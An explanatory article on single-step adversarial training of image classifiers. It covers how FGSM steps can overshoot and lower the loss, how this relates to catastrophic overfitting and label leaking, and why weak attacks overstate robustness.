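# Abnormal adversarial examples: when an attack used in training lowers the loss, and how to prevent it

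## Adversarial training with one gradient step, and how it fails

Adversarial training teaches neural networks, most often image classifiers, to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each image to raise the network's error on it, and the network learns from the altered image. The version that needs the least computation alters each image with one gradient step, which sometimes lowers the error instead. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, named the training images where this happens abnormal adversarial examples and linked them to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of the robustness built up in training.

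### From image to loss

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to make a model misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. To see how it works, follow one image through a classifier. The network takes in the pixel values x and puts out one score for each class, the logits z₁ to z_K. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that falls to the true class y:

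$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

A network's loss is about 0.1 when it gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal, so the prediction changes when an image crosses it. An attacker who raises the loss on an image moves the image towards that boundary and, if it moves far enough, across it.

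The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the usual budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by up to eight levels. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers.

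Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation holds the network's weights θ fixed and searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss on image x, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can do much harm on that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

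Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The problem is NP-hard, as de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Make Some Noise*, so training approximates the maximum with gradient steps.

### One step or many

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It treats the loss as a straight line around the image. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Then

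$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

and each term of the sum is largest when the pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction of its own gradient. The best perturbation for a linear loss is therefore

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

and the predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Thousands of tiny changes add up, which is why an invisible perturbation can do so much. In one of the original tests a maxout network, an early type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images with an average confidence of 97.6%. But the formula comes with no guarantee for a curved loss. If the slope changes direction somewhere along the step, the real rise can fall well short of the predicted one.

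Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with curvature by taking smaller steps:

1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip the total change to each value back to the range from −ε to +ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times for PGD-10.

Mądry and colleagues had good reason to trust this procedure. When they ran it from many random points around the same image, the loss levelled off after a few steps, and 100,000 restarts on an image ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would rarely find examples with a much higher loss.

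Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, and the weight update that follows needs another pair. Ordinary training thus takes one pair of passes per batch of images, FGSM training takes two, and PGD training with N steps takes N + 1. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed FGSM and PGD training on the same hardware. One epoch (a full pass over the training images) took 104.94 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25.36 seconds with FGSM, a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from the number of passes.

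### Adding noise before the step

A single-step attack can also begin from a random start, as PGD often does. It adds noise η to the input x, computes the gradient at x + η, and takes a step δ from there, so the network trains on x + η + δ. In plain FGSM, η is zero.

RS-FGSM, the version by Wong and colleagues, draws η for each pixel value uniformly between −ε and +ε, takes a step of 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the total change to the budget. With a budget of eight levels, the step is ten levels. Suppose the gradient is positive for one pixel value, so the step raises it. If the noise has already raised the value by three levels, the step brings the total change to thirteen, which is clipped to eight. If the noise has lowered it by six, the total change is plus four.

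De Jorge and colleagues objected to the clipping because, when the noise is strong, it removes much of the gradient step and leaves something closer to random noise than to an attack. Their N-FGSM treats the noise as data augmentation, a random variation of the training image, and starts the attack from the noisy image as if it were the original. It draws the noise uniformly between −2ε and +2ε, takes a step of size ε, and does not clip the sum to the budget, so a pixel value can change by up to 3ε during training. At test time the attacker must still stay within ε.

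Noise doesn't require computing a gradient, so the single-step procedures all need about the same amount of computation. The last column of the table gives the training times that Pan and Yao (2026) measured in *FastAT Benchmark* for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network.

| Procedure | Random start η | Step | Clipping to ±ε | Pairs of passes per update | Training time |
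|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | not needed | 2 | 1,996 s |
| RS-FGSM | uniform in ±ε | 1.25ε | yes | 2 | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | uniform in ±2ε | ε | no | 2 | 1,941 s |
| PGD, N steps | none, or uniform in ±ε | N steps of α | after every step | N + 1 | 6,954 s |

### The collapse

For years researchers considered FGSM training ineffective because multi-step attacks defeated the networks it produced. Wong and colleagues showed that it could work and how it fails. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. With plain FGSM, the network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. Adding a random start raised accuracy on attacked images to 44.01%, and also lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, not far below the 50.69% of a network trained with seven-step PGD and the same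 speed-ups. Lengthening the step further, to 16/255, reduced accuracy on attacked images to 0.00%.

The networks that scored zero had been reasonably robust earlier in training. Within a couple of epochs, their accuracy against PGD fell to zero, while they still classified FGSM images correctly. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, accuracy against PGD vanishes on the training images too. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define it as a sudden rise in accuracy against the weaker attack used in training and a simultaneous sudden fall in accuracy against a stronger one. The network has overfitted to the training attack. They also produced the collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool, a different attack,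 so the sign step of FGSM is not essential to it.

A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. De Jorge and colleagues saw RS-FGSM fail on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same budget at which it had succeeded for Wong and colleagues. Differences in training settings may explain this, since Wong and colleagues had warned that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs can make a run fail. As a stopgap, they tested the network on a single batch with five-step PGD and halted training when accuracy dropped. With this check, plain FGSM reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but the shortened training left clean accuracy at 71.14%.

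Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, offers a recent and unusually detailed record. In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, again at 8/255, accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 25 batches. At that resolution the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy on clean images rose meanwhile: across one interval of 100 batches it went from 73% to 80% as accuracy against PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11%. Someone watching only clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy would have thought the run was going well. (Pan attributes the collapse to a drift of the weights that barely alters the training loss, which is a claim about cause and needs separate examination.)

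Pan also gives a working definition of collapse that can be checked from a training log. A run has collapsed if accuracy against PGD-10 drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy against FGSM remains above 30%. The last condition excludes runs in which the network has failed altogether.

### Why a weak attack flatters a network

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. A weak attack misses more of these examples, which makes the limit looser.

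Gradient attacks tend to fail when the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss further away, a condition called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh partly. The paper lists warning signs of masking, including single-step attacks that outperform multi-step ones and random search that succeeds where gradient attacks fail. Neither would happen if the multi-step attack worked properly.

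Single-step adversarial training tends to produce masking by itself. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why before the term "catastrophic overfitting" was in use. When a single gradient step replaces the inner maximum of the objective, a network can reach a low loss either by being robust throughout the budget or by having a loss surface so sharply curved near the data that the step misses dangerous perturbations that still exist. The training loss does not distinguish between the two. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, a single-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved, but only 7% on a network that had undergone single-step adversarial training. The second network's gradients were larger on average, so its loss surface had not gone flat, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack.

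Using more attack steps helps, but a few may not be enough. In Pan's run, accuracy against a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while accuracy against PGD-10 collapsed.

Even a long PGD attack can mislead, partly because of the loss it climbs. When the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant can bring this about without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack with such failures in mind. It combines four attacks:

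- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy;
- the same procedure with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits leaves unchanged;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, and it uses the same settings for every network so that a defender can't get a good score by tuning the attack badly. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a gap of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The gap was small for the CIFAR-10 network of Wong and colleagues, which scored 43.21% instead of 46.06%. Another model had a robust accuracy of 79.67% against the cross-entropy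 attack alone, but 40.22% against all four attacks. AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences.

For single-step training, the choice of evaluation attack can determine whether a collapse is visible. In two collapsed runs of a more elaborate single-step method, Pan measured about 25% accuracy against 50-step PGD, which might pass for mediocre robustness, but about 7.5% against AutoAttack.

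Reported accuracy also depends on which network is tested, so a good score in a comparison of methods doesn't prove that training was stable. Pan and Yao average the weights over the course of training and keep the version with the highest accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out images. Plain FGSM then reaches 42.99% against PGD-10, even though the accuracy of the unaveraged weights can fall to almost zero later in the run.

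Multi-step tests also add passes to a training method chosen because it needs few. Lin and colleagues instead compared two losses that single-step training with a random start already computes for every image: the loss at x + η, when it prepares the attack, and the loss at x + η + δ, when it updates the weights.

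## When a step meant to raise the loss lowers it

### What counts as abnormal

With a random start, the gradient step begins at the noisy image x + η, so Lin and colleagues measure its effect from there. An example is abnormal if

$$\ell(x+\eta, y; \theta) > \ell(x+\eta+\delta, y; \theta), \qquad \delta = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta, y; \theta)\big)$$

Here α is the step size, the distance that each pixel value moves. The paper's printed definition omits α, but its training algorithm includes it. An example whose loss rises or stays the same is normal. Whether an example is abnormal depends on the image, the noise, the step size and the current weights. The same image can be abnormal in one epoch and normal in the next because the noise and weights change.

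Later papers sometimes describe the comparison differently. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a single-step method that adapts its step size, describes abnormal examples as having a lower loss than the original clean images, but its appendix repeats the formula with the random start. The two descriptions are equivalent for plain FGSM, where η is zero, but can disagree otherwise. If a clean image has a loss of 0.50, the noise raises it to 0.70, and the gradient step lowers it to 0.60, the example is abnormal under the formula even though its loss is higher than the clean image's. If the noise instead lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.30 and the step raises it to 0.40, the example is normal under the formula even though its loss is lower than the clean image's.

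The formula is a better test of the attack than a comparison with the clean image, which would mix the effect of the gradient step with that of the random noise. The noise has no particular direction, so it can lower the loss by chance even when the gradient step works correctly. Comparing with the clean image would also require another forward pass, since training with a random start doesn't otherwise use the clean image's loss.

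### Lower loss and correct predictions

A fall in loss means only that the network gives the true class a higher probability. If that probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while another class has 0.70, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the prediction is still wrong. An attack that cuts the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.51 without changing the correct prediction. The network can therefore misclassify an abnormal example and correctly classify a normal one.

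Only a very low or very high loss determines whether the prediction is correct. If the loss is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the true class has more than half the probability, so the network predicts it. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) means the true class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

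A step that lowers the loss can still leave an image close to the decision boundary. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the first is the true class. A step that changes them to 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.73, so the example is abnormal, but the image is now close to the boundary because the two highest classes are almost level. Lin and colleagues sketch normal examples as crossing the boundary or moving closer to it, and abnormal ones as moving away from it, which is usually accurate but doesn't follow from the definition.

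### How a gradient step overshoots

Let g be the gradient at the noisy image and p its sign, a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per pixel value. As the image moves in direction p, the loss begins to change at the rate gᵀp, which equals ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradients in FGSM's linear prediction. Unless the gradient is zero, this rate is positive, so a small enough step raises the loss.

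An abnormal example therefore occurs only when the loss rises and then falls below its starting value within one step. So for every abnormal example, some shorter step in the same direction would have raised the loss and produced a stronger adversarial example.

To estimate how far is too far, Teymourian and colleagues approximate the loss along this line by a quadratic:

$$\ell(x+\eta+\alpha p) \approx \ell(x+\eta) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, p^\top H p$$

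H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with about 9.4 million entries, but the formula uses only the single number pᵀHp, which is the rate at which the slope changes along the step. After a distance α, the slope is ‖g‖₁ + α pᵀHp.

If pᵀHp is positive, the slope gets steeper and the loss keeps rising. If it is negative, the slope shrinks until it reaches zero at

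$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|g\|_1}{|p^\top H p|}$$

and the loss peaks there. A parabola is symmetric about its peak, so the loss returns to its starting value at 2α* and is lower beyond that point. Under the quadratic model, then, an example is abnormal when pᵀHp is negative and the step is longer than 2α*.

For example, a noisy image might have a loss of 0.8, a gradient with ‖g‖₁ = 30, and pᵀHp = −3000. The loss then peaks at α* = 30/3000 = 0.01, or 2.55/255. The table compares the loss along the line with the linear prediction that FGSM relies on.

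| Step size | Loss if linear | Loss if quadratic | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +30 |
| 1/255 | 0.92 | 0.89 | +18 |
| 2.55/255 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 1.27 | 0.90 | −17 |
| 5.1/255 | 1.40 | 0.80 | −30 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.26 | −64 |

At the usual step of 8/255, the loss falls to 0.26 and the probability of the true class rises from 45% to 77%. The linear prediction was a loss of 1.74, which would have cut that probability to about 18%. A step less than a third as long would have made a stronger attack.

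Nobody has to compute the Hessian to detect this. If g′ is the gradient at the perturbed image, the slope there is pᵀg′, and the difference between the two slopes gives the curvature:

$$p^\top H p \approx \frac{p^\top g' - \|g\|_1}{\alpha}$$

Training already runs a backward pass at the perturbed image in order to update the weights, and extending that pass to the pixels adds almost nothing to the cost. In the quadratic model, an example becomes abnormal when the downward slope at the end is steeper than the upward slope at the start. The table shows this change at 5.1/255, where the slope has gone from +30 to −30. (Teymourian and colleagues use the same pair of gradients to set the step size during training.)

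The sign step makes overshooting easier because it moves every pixel value by the same distance, however small its gradient. Moving a pixel value with a gradient near zero adds almost nothing to the expected rise, α‖g‖₁, but can add as much to the curvature term as moving any other. Together, thousands of these moves can reduce the loss through the curvature term while adding little to the expected rise. Teymourian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting the curvature along the eigenvectors of H, directions that can be treated separately. They pair each pixel value with one eigenvector and argue that pairs with a small gradient are the most likely to lower the loss. The pairing is loose because an eigenvector usually involves many pixels, so only the total over all pairs determines whether the loss falls.

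### Where the quadratic model fails

If the table is extended to slightly larger steps, the predicted loss reaches zero just short of 9/255 and falls to −0.33 at 10/255, the step that RS-FGSM takes for a budget of 8/255. Cross-entropy loss can't be negative, so a real loss curve has to flatten out before it falls that far. The approximation can therefore be used to predict that a long step overshoots, but not how low the loss ends up. Teymourian and colleagues also warn that the approximation becomes unreliable for large steps, and they cap the step size they calculate from it.

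For most of the image networks in this research, pᵀHp in the formula makes sense as the average change of slope over the whole step, rather than as the curvature at the starting point. The difference between the two gradients measures this average. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. When a network's normalisation settings are fixed, its logits are linear functions of the pixels inside each of many small regions. The cross-entropy of linear logits never bends downwards, so pᵀHp can't be negative within a region. The downward bend has to come from the borders between regions, where the slope changes abruptly, and a long step crosses many of these borders.

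If the loss rises at the start of a line and ends lower than it began, it must reach a peak somewhere in between. This is true for a loss of any shape, so the argument does not depend on the quadratic.

### Why many small steps usually avoid it

PGD computes a new gradient after each step, so unlike a single long step, it can change direction when the loss starts to fall. Its shorter steps also overshoot only when the curvature is much sharper. In the quadratic model, a step of 8/255 lowers the loss when the size of pᵀHp exceeds about 64 times ‖g‖₁. For a step of 2/255, the threshold is four times as high.

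In the worked example, suppose PGD moves along the same line in steps of 2/255. The first step raises the loss from 0.80 to 0.94. The slope is still slightly positive there, so the second step continues to 4/255, where the loss is 0.90 and the slope is negative. The third step goes back to 2/255, and the attack then alternates between the two points. After ten steps it is at 4/255 with a loss of 0.90, not far below the peak of 0.95. On a real image, the gradients for different pixel values change sign at different times, so PGD usually leaves the line and can find a better direction.

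Even short steps can fail to raise the loss. Two steps of 4/255 on the same line would take the image to 4/255 and back to where it began, leaving the loss unchanged. Standard PGD also keeps the last point it reaches, even if an earlier one had a higher loss. The adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack addresses both weaknesses by shortening its steps when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far.

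Training with several steps also changes the network under attack. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*, note that the loss of networks trained this way is almost linear around each input, and that single-step training loses this property. An almost linear loss has a small pᵀHp, so a step is less likely to overshoot. Lin and colleagues still found abnormal examples during multi-step adversarial training, and took them as evidence that the loss of those networks is also not smooth in places. A few abnormal examples therefore do not mean that a network has collapsed or is about to.

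### A wrong answer between two right ones

If the loss peaks high enough partway along the step, the network misclassifies the images near the peak, so its prediction goes from right to wrong and back to right along the step. Kim, Lee and Lee found this pattern in collapsed networks and named it decision boundary distortion (*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, 2021).

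They tracked RS-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 batch by batch during a collapse in the 71st epoch. Once accuracy against seven-step PGD began to fall, the average size of the PGD perturbations fell too. When a network's loss is nearly linear, attacks tend to use the full budget because the loss keeps rising up to the budget's edge. Smaller perturbations suggest that the highest loss has moved inside the budget. Meanwhile, the squared length of the gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier level, a sign of a much steeper loss surface.

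Kim and colleagues then plotted the loss around a picture of a dog, with the FGSM direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. Before the collapse, the network classified the picture correctly everywhere in the plot. After training on the FGSM example, the network still classified that example correctly, but a narrow band of wrong predictions appeared between it and the original picture. The band widened with further training.

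To measure how common such bands are, Kim and colleagues take the images that the network classifies correctly both without a perturbation and after a full FGSM step. Distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassifies after some shorter step in the same direction. If the network classifies 80 images correctly at both ends and misclassifies 60 of them somewhere in between, distortion is 75%. They test 100 points along each line, which can miss a band narrower than the gap between neighbouring points, so the measured share is a lower limit.

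Over a run of 200 epochs, distortion appeared in epoch 22, when accuracy against PGD collapsed. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and accuracy recovered. Then the distortion and the collapse returned for good. Training with two-step PGD never produced measurable distortion, and neither did TRADES, a multi-step method that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. The match in timing is strong evidence that distortion and collapse occur together, though measurements taken once per epoch can't show which starts first.

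Distortion and abnormality overlap, but an image can show either one without the other. If the loss rises from 0.1 to 3 and ends at 0.3, the image shows distortion, but the example is normal because the loss ended higher than it began. In the worked example, the loss goes from 0.80 to 0.95 and then to 0.26, so the example is abnormal, but the network may predict the right class throughout, in which case there is no distortion. Distortion is also measured only on images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and many abnormal examples could come from the rest. This may be why two-step PGD training can have no measured distortion even though Lin and colleagues find abnormal examples in multi-step training.

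The collapsed networks of Kim and colleagues averaged 84.5% accuracy on clean test images, 95.1% on FGSM images and 0.1% under 50-step PGD. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly and counted the rest as errors, FGSM accuracy was 84.4%. So FGSM broke almost none of the correct predictions, and accuracy rose because it corrected wrong predictions on about 11% of the test images.

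Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the fixed length of the step, rather than its direction, and propose a training method that checks shorter steps along the same line. Their explanation is consistent with the overshoot, because the direction does lead to a higher loss, but the attack doesn't check the points between the start and end of the step.

Other researchers have seen the same shape. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli drew cross-sections through the decision boundary before and after FGSM training collapsed. After the collapse, they found a new boundary along the attack direction, and small FGSM perturbations worked better than large ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) includes a plot of an FGSM-trained network with a similar band of wrong predictions inside the budget.

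*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) used RS-FGSM to train on separate groups of CIFAR-10 images. As the step size grew, training collapsed first on the group with the largest gradients, and the loss then peaked in the middle of the budget. In the quadratic model, a larger gradient moves the peak further out if the curvature stays the same. If the model applies here, the downward curvature must have grown faster than the gradient for the peak to fall inside the budget.

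Overshooting is typical of collapse under FGSM, where the step length is fixed, but catastrophic overfitting can also occur without it. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one-step DeepFool, which sets its own step length by estimating the distance to the decision boundary. When training collapsed, they found no new boundary along the attack direction. The perturbations had become too short to be effective, while longer ones in the same direction still worked better.

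### Accuracy against the length of the step

Teymourian and colleagues studied the same distortion by measuring the FGSM accuracy of a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, for many perturbation sizes. These included negative sizes, which move the image against the sign of the gradient. If the loss is nearly linear, accuracy should fall steadily as a positive perturbation grows, and a negative perturbation should make the image easier to classify.

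The collapsed network's accuracy instead dropped sharply at 2/255, recovered to an unexpectedly high level at 6/255, was high at −2/255 and dropped again at −6/255. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network does well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others in the same direction. The table uses accuracies they published for several sizes on CIFAR-10 to compare their FGSM-trained network with one trained on ten-step PGD.

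| Perturbation size at test time | FGSM-trained: accuracy against FGSM | FGSM-trained: accuracy against PGD | PGD-trained: accuracy against FGSM | PGD-trained: accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

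Lengthening the FGSM step from 3/255 to 5/255 raised the collapsed network's accuracy by 53 percentage points. FGSM uses the same direction for both lengths, so the network must have misclassified at least 53% of the test images at 3/255 and classified them correctly at 5/255. The fold in the boundary therefore appears for most images, and the plotted examples are not unusual. The PGD-trained network's accuracy, by contrast, falls with every increase in step length.

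Accuracy doesn't have to peak exactly at the training budget. The network was trained at 8/255, but of the sizes in the table, its accuracy is highest at 5/255. The position of the peak still depends on the training perturbation. When Teymourian and colleagues trained with larger budgets, the peak moved to larger sizes, and with smaller budgets it became sharper. They observed the same pattern on other datasets.

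Their explanation starts with the attack's lack of variety. Plain FGSM always moves an image by the same distance, so training only tests the loss at the end of that step. The network can lower the loss there and leave it high between the original image and that point. On this account, most abnormal examples appear when an attack on a distorted network uses the same step size as training, because it lands where training has pushed the loss down. A random start makes it harder for the network to become distorted in this way, because it varies where the attack begins and ends.

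Both Kim et al. and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already reported this distortion, in which smaller steps can be more effective. The new findings from the sweep over perturbation sizes are the behaviour on the opposite side of the image and the link between the peak and the training budget.

### The loss surface around an image

Plots of the loss surface can show whether this shape comes from the collapse or is common in neural networks. Teymourian and colleagues plotted the loss around images from CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets, one of bowel tissue and one of kidney cells. They compared ordinary training, collapsed FGSM training and robust training. Ordinary networks also had uneven surfaces, but without a consistent pattern. The collapsed networks consistently had a bump in the loss close to the original image, followed by a flatter stretch further along the FGSM direction. A quadratic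 can describe the near side of that bump but not the flatter stretch beyond it.

They also show how the bump develops. Early in FGSM training, the surface is close to linear and the network resists FGSM and PGD about equally well. A few weight updates before the collapse, the boundary begins to wrap around the original and the perturbed image, and the loss between them bends while the predictions there are still correct. The bend then grows until the network misclassifies points in that region, and PGD finds them. In the intermediate stage, comparing losses can detect a change that counting wrong predictions would miss.

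Lin and colleagues looked for an early difference between individual images. They trained a network with RS-FGSM at 16/255 and plotted the loss surface around abnormal and normal examples from the eighth epoch, one epoch before the network collapsed. The surface was visibly less linear around the abnormal examples. They concluded that the network was already slightly distorted in places before its robust accuracy fell.

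Some of that difference follows from the definition. The loss must have risen and fallen again along the attack direction to produce an abnormal example, so the surface around it can't be linear, which isn't required of a normal example. The plots are also two-dimensional slices through a space with 3,072 dimensions. The timing of the overshoot is more informative, because it already occurred on some images one epoch before the collapse, when the network still resisted multi-step attacks.

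## How a network learns to find perturbed images easier than clean ones

Curvature explains how a gradient step can overshoot, but not why training would produce that curvature. One possible reason is that the perturbation reveals the true label. FGSM computes its step from that label, so images of different classes tend to receive different perturbations. A network that can distinguish these perturbations lowers its training loss without getting better at recognising what is in the image.

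### Labels that leak through the attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) observed this effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3 networks on batches of 32 images, half clean and half perturbed in a single step. They drew a random budget of up to 16/255 for each perturbed image, because networks trained at one fixed budget had become robust only at that budget.

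One network was trained on FGSM images and another on images from the least-likely-class attack, which takes a single step to raise the probability of the class the network rates least likely. This attack doesn't need the true label. The table shows each network's accuracy on 50,000 held-out images perturbed by the attack used in its training.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
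|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An FGSM step of 8/255 raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, so it must have corrected the network's prediction on at least 12.1% of the images.

Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed by an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies the same image when a corresponding attack did not use it. Because this definition depends on predictions rather than losses, an example with a leaked label is not necessarily abnormal.

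They argued that a one-step attack changes images in such a simple, predictable way that a network can learn to recognise the change. The effect vanished when they used attacks without the true label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because the results are more varied. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM.

They also re-examined an older FGSM-trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It leaked labels on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, at a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range. The attack caused many more errors than it corrected, which is why nobody had noticed the leaking.

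A linear classifier with two classes shows how much a perturbation can reveal about an image's class. Suppose it predicts class A when w·x is positive and class B when w·x is negative. FGSM then adds −ε·sign(w) to every image of class A and +ε·sign(w) to every image of class B. All images of a class receive the same perturbation, so a second network could classify them from the perturbation alone. The linear classifier can't benefit, because the perturbation always lowers its score for the true class, but a network with a curved loss can benefit if the score falls at the start of the step and recovers before the end.

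### Leaking without the true label

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) reports label leaking in a network trained only on the least-likely-class attack. The 110-layer network correctly classified 92.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 95.2% of images perturbed by an FGSM step of 16/255. An iterative version of FGSM with a budget of 4/255 cut its accuracy to 9.2%.

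This result seems to contradict Kurakin and colleagues' because the two groups ran different tests. In the table above, the network was both trained and tested on the least-likely-class attack. Na and colleagues tested with FGSM, which, unlike that attack, uses the true label. Against the least-likely-class attack at 16/255, their network scored 90.7%, slightly below its clean accuracy. In an appendix, Kurakin and colleagues also tested a network trained on the least-likely-class attack against FGSM. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% at 2/255 to 76.2% at 8/255, almost level with the 76.3% on clean images.

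The cross-entropy formula shows how training without the true label can still have this effect. Write ∇z_j for the gradient of the logit of class j with respect to the pixels. FGSM takes the sign of

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y)$$

while the least-likely-class attack, with target class t, takes the sign of

$$\nabla z_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j \;\approx\; \nabla z_t - \nabla z_y \quad \text{when } p_y \approx 1$$

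Both directions lower the true class's logit when the network is confident and correct. The least-likely-class attack therefore reveals the class the network already predicts, which is usually the true class late in training.

Na and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the gradient changes along the attack direction, which doesn't involve recognising labels. They measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient after an FGSM step, averaged over 128 test images. In adversarially trained 20-layer networks, the correlation fell faster along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and became slightly negative for FGSM steps of about 1/255 to 3/255. A negative correlation suggests that the loss has started to fall in the direction of the attack, so a longer step makes the image easier to classify. They conclude that label leaking is a natural result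 of adversarial training.

This early measurement is only weak evidence of the overshoot. The average was just below zero, and the values varied widely between images. A loss that has started to fall may also still be above its starting value. And the accuracy gain appeared at 16/255, in a much deeper network than those used for the gradient measurements.

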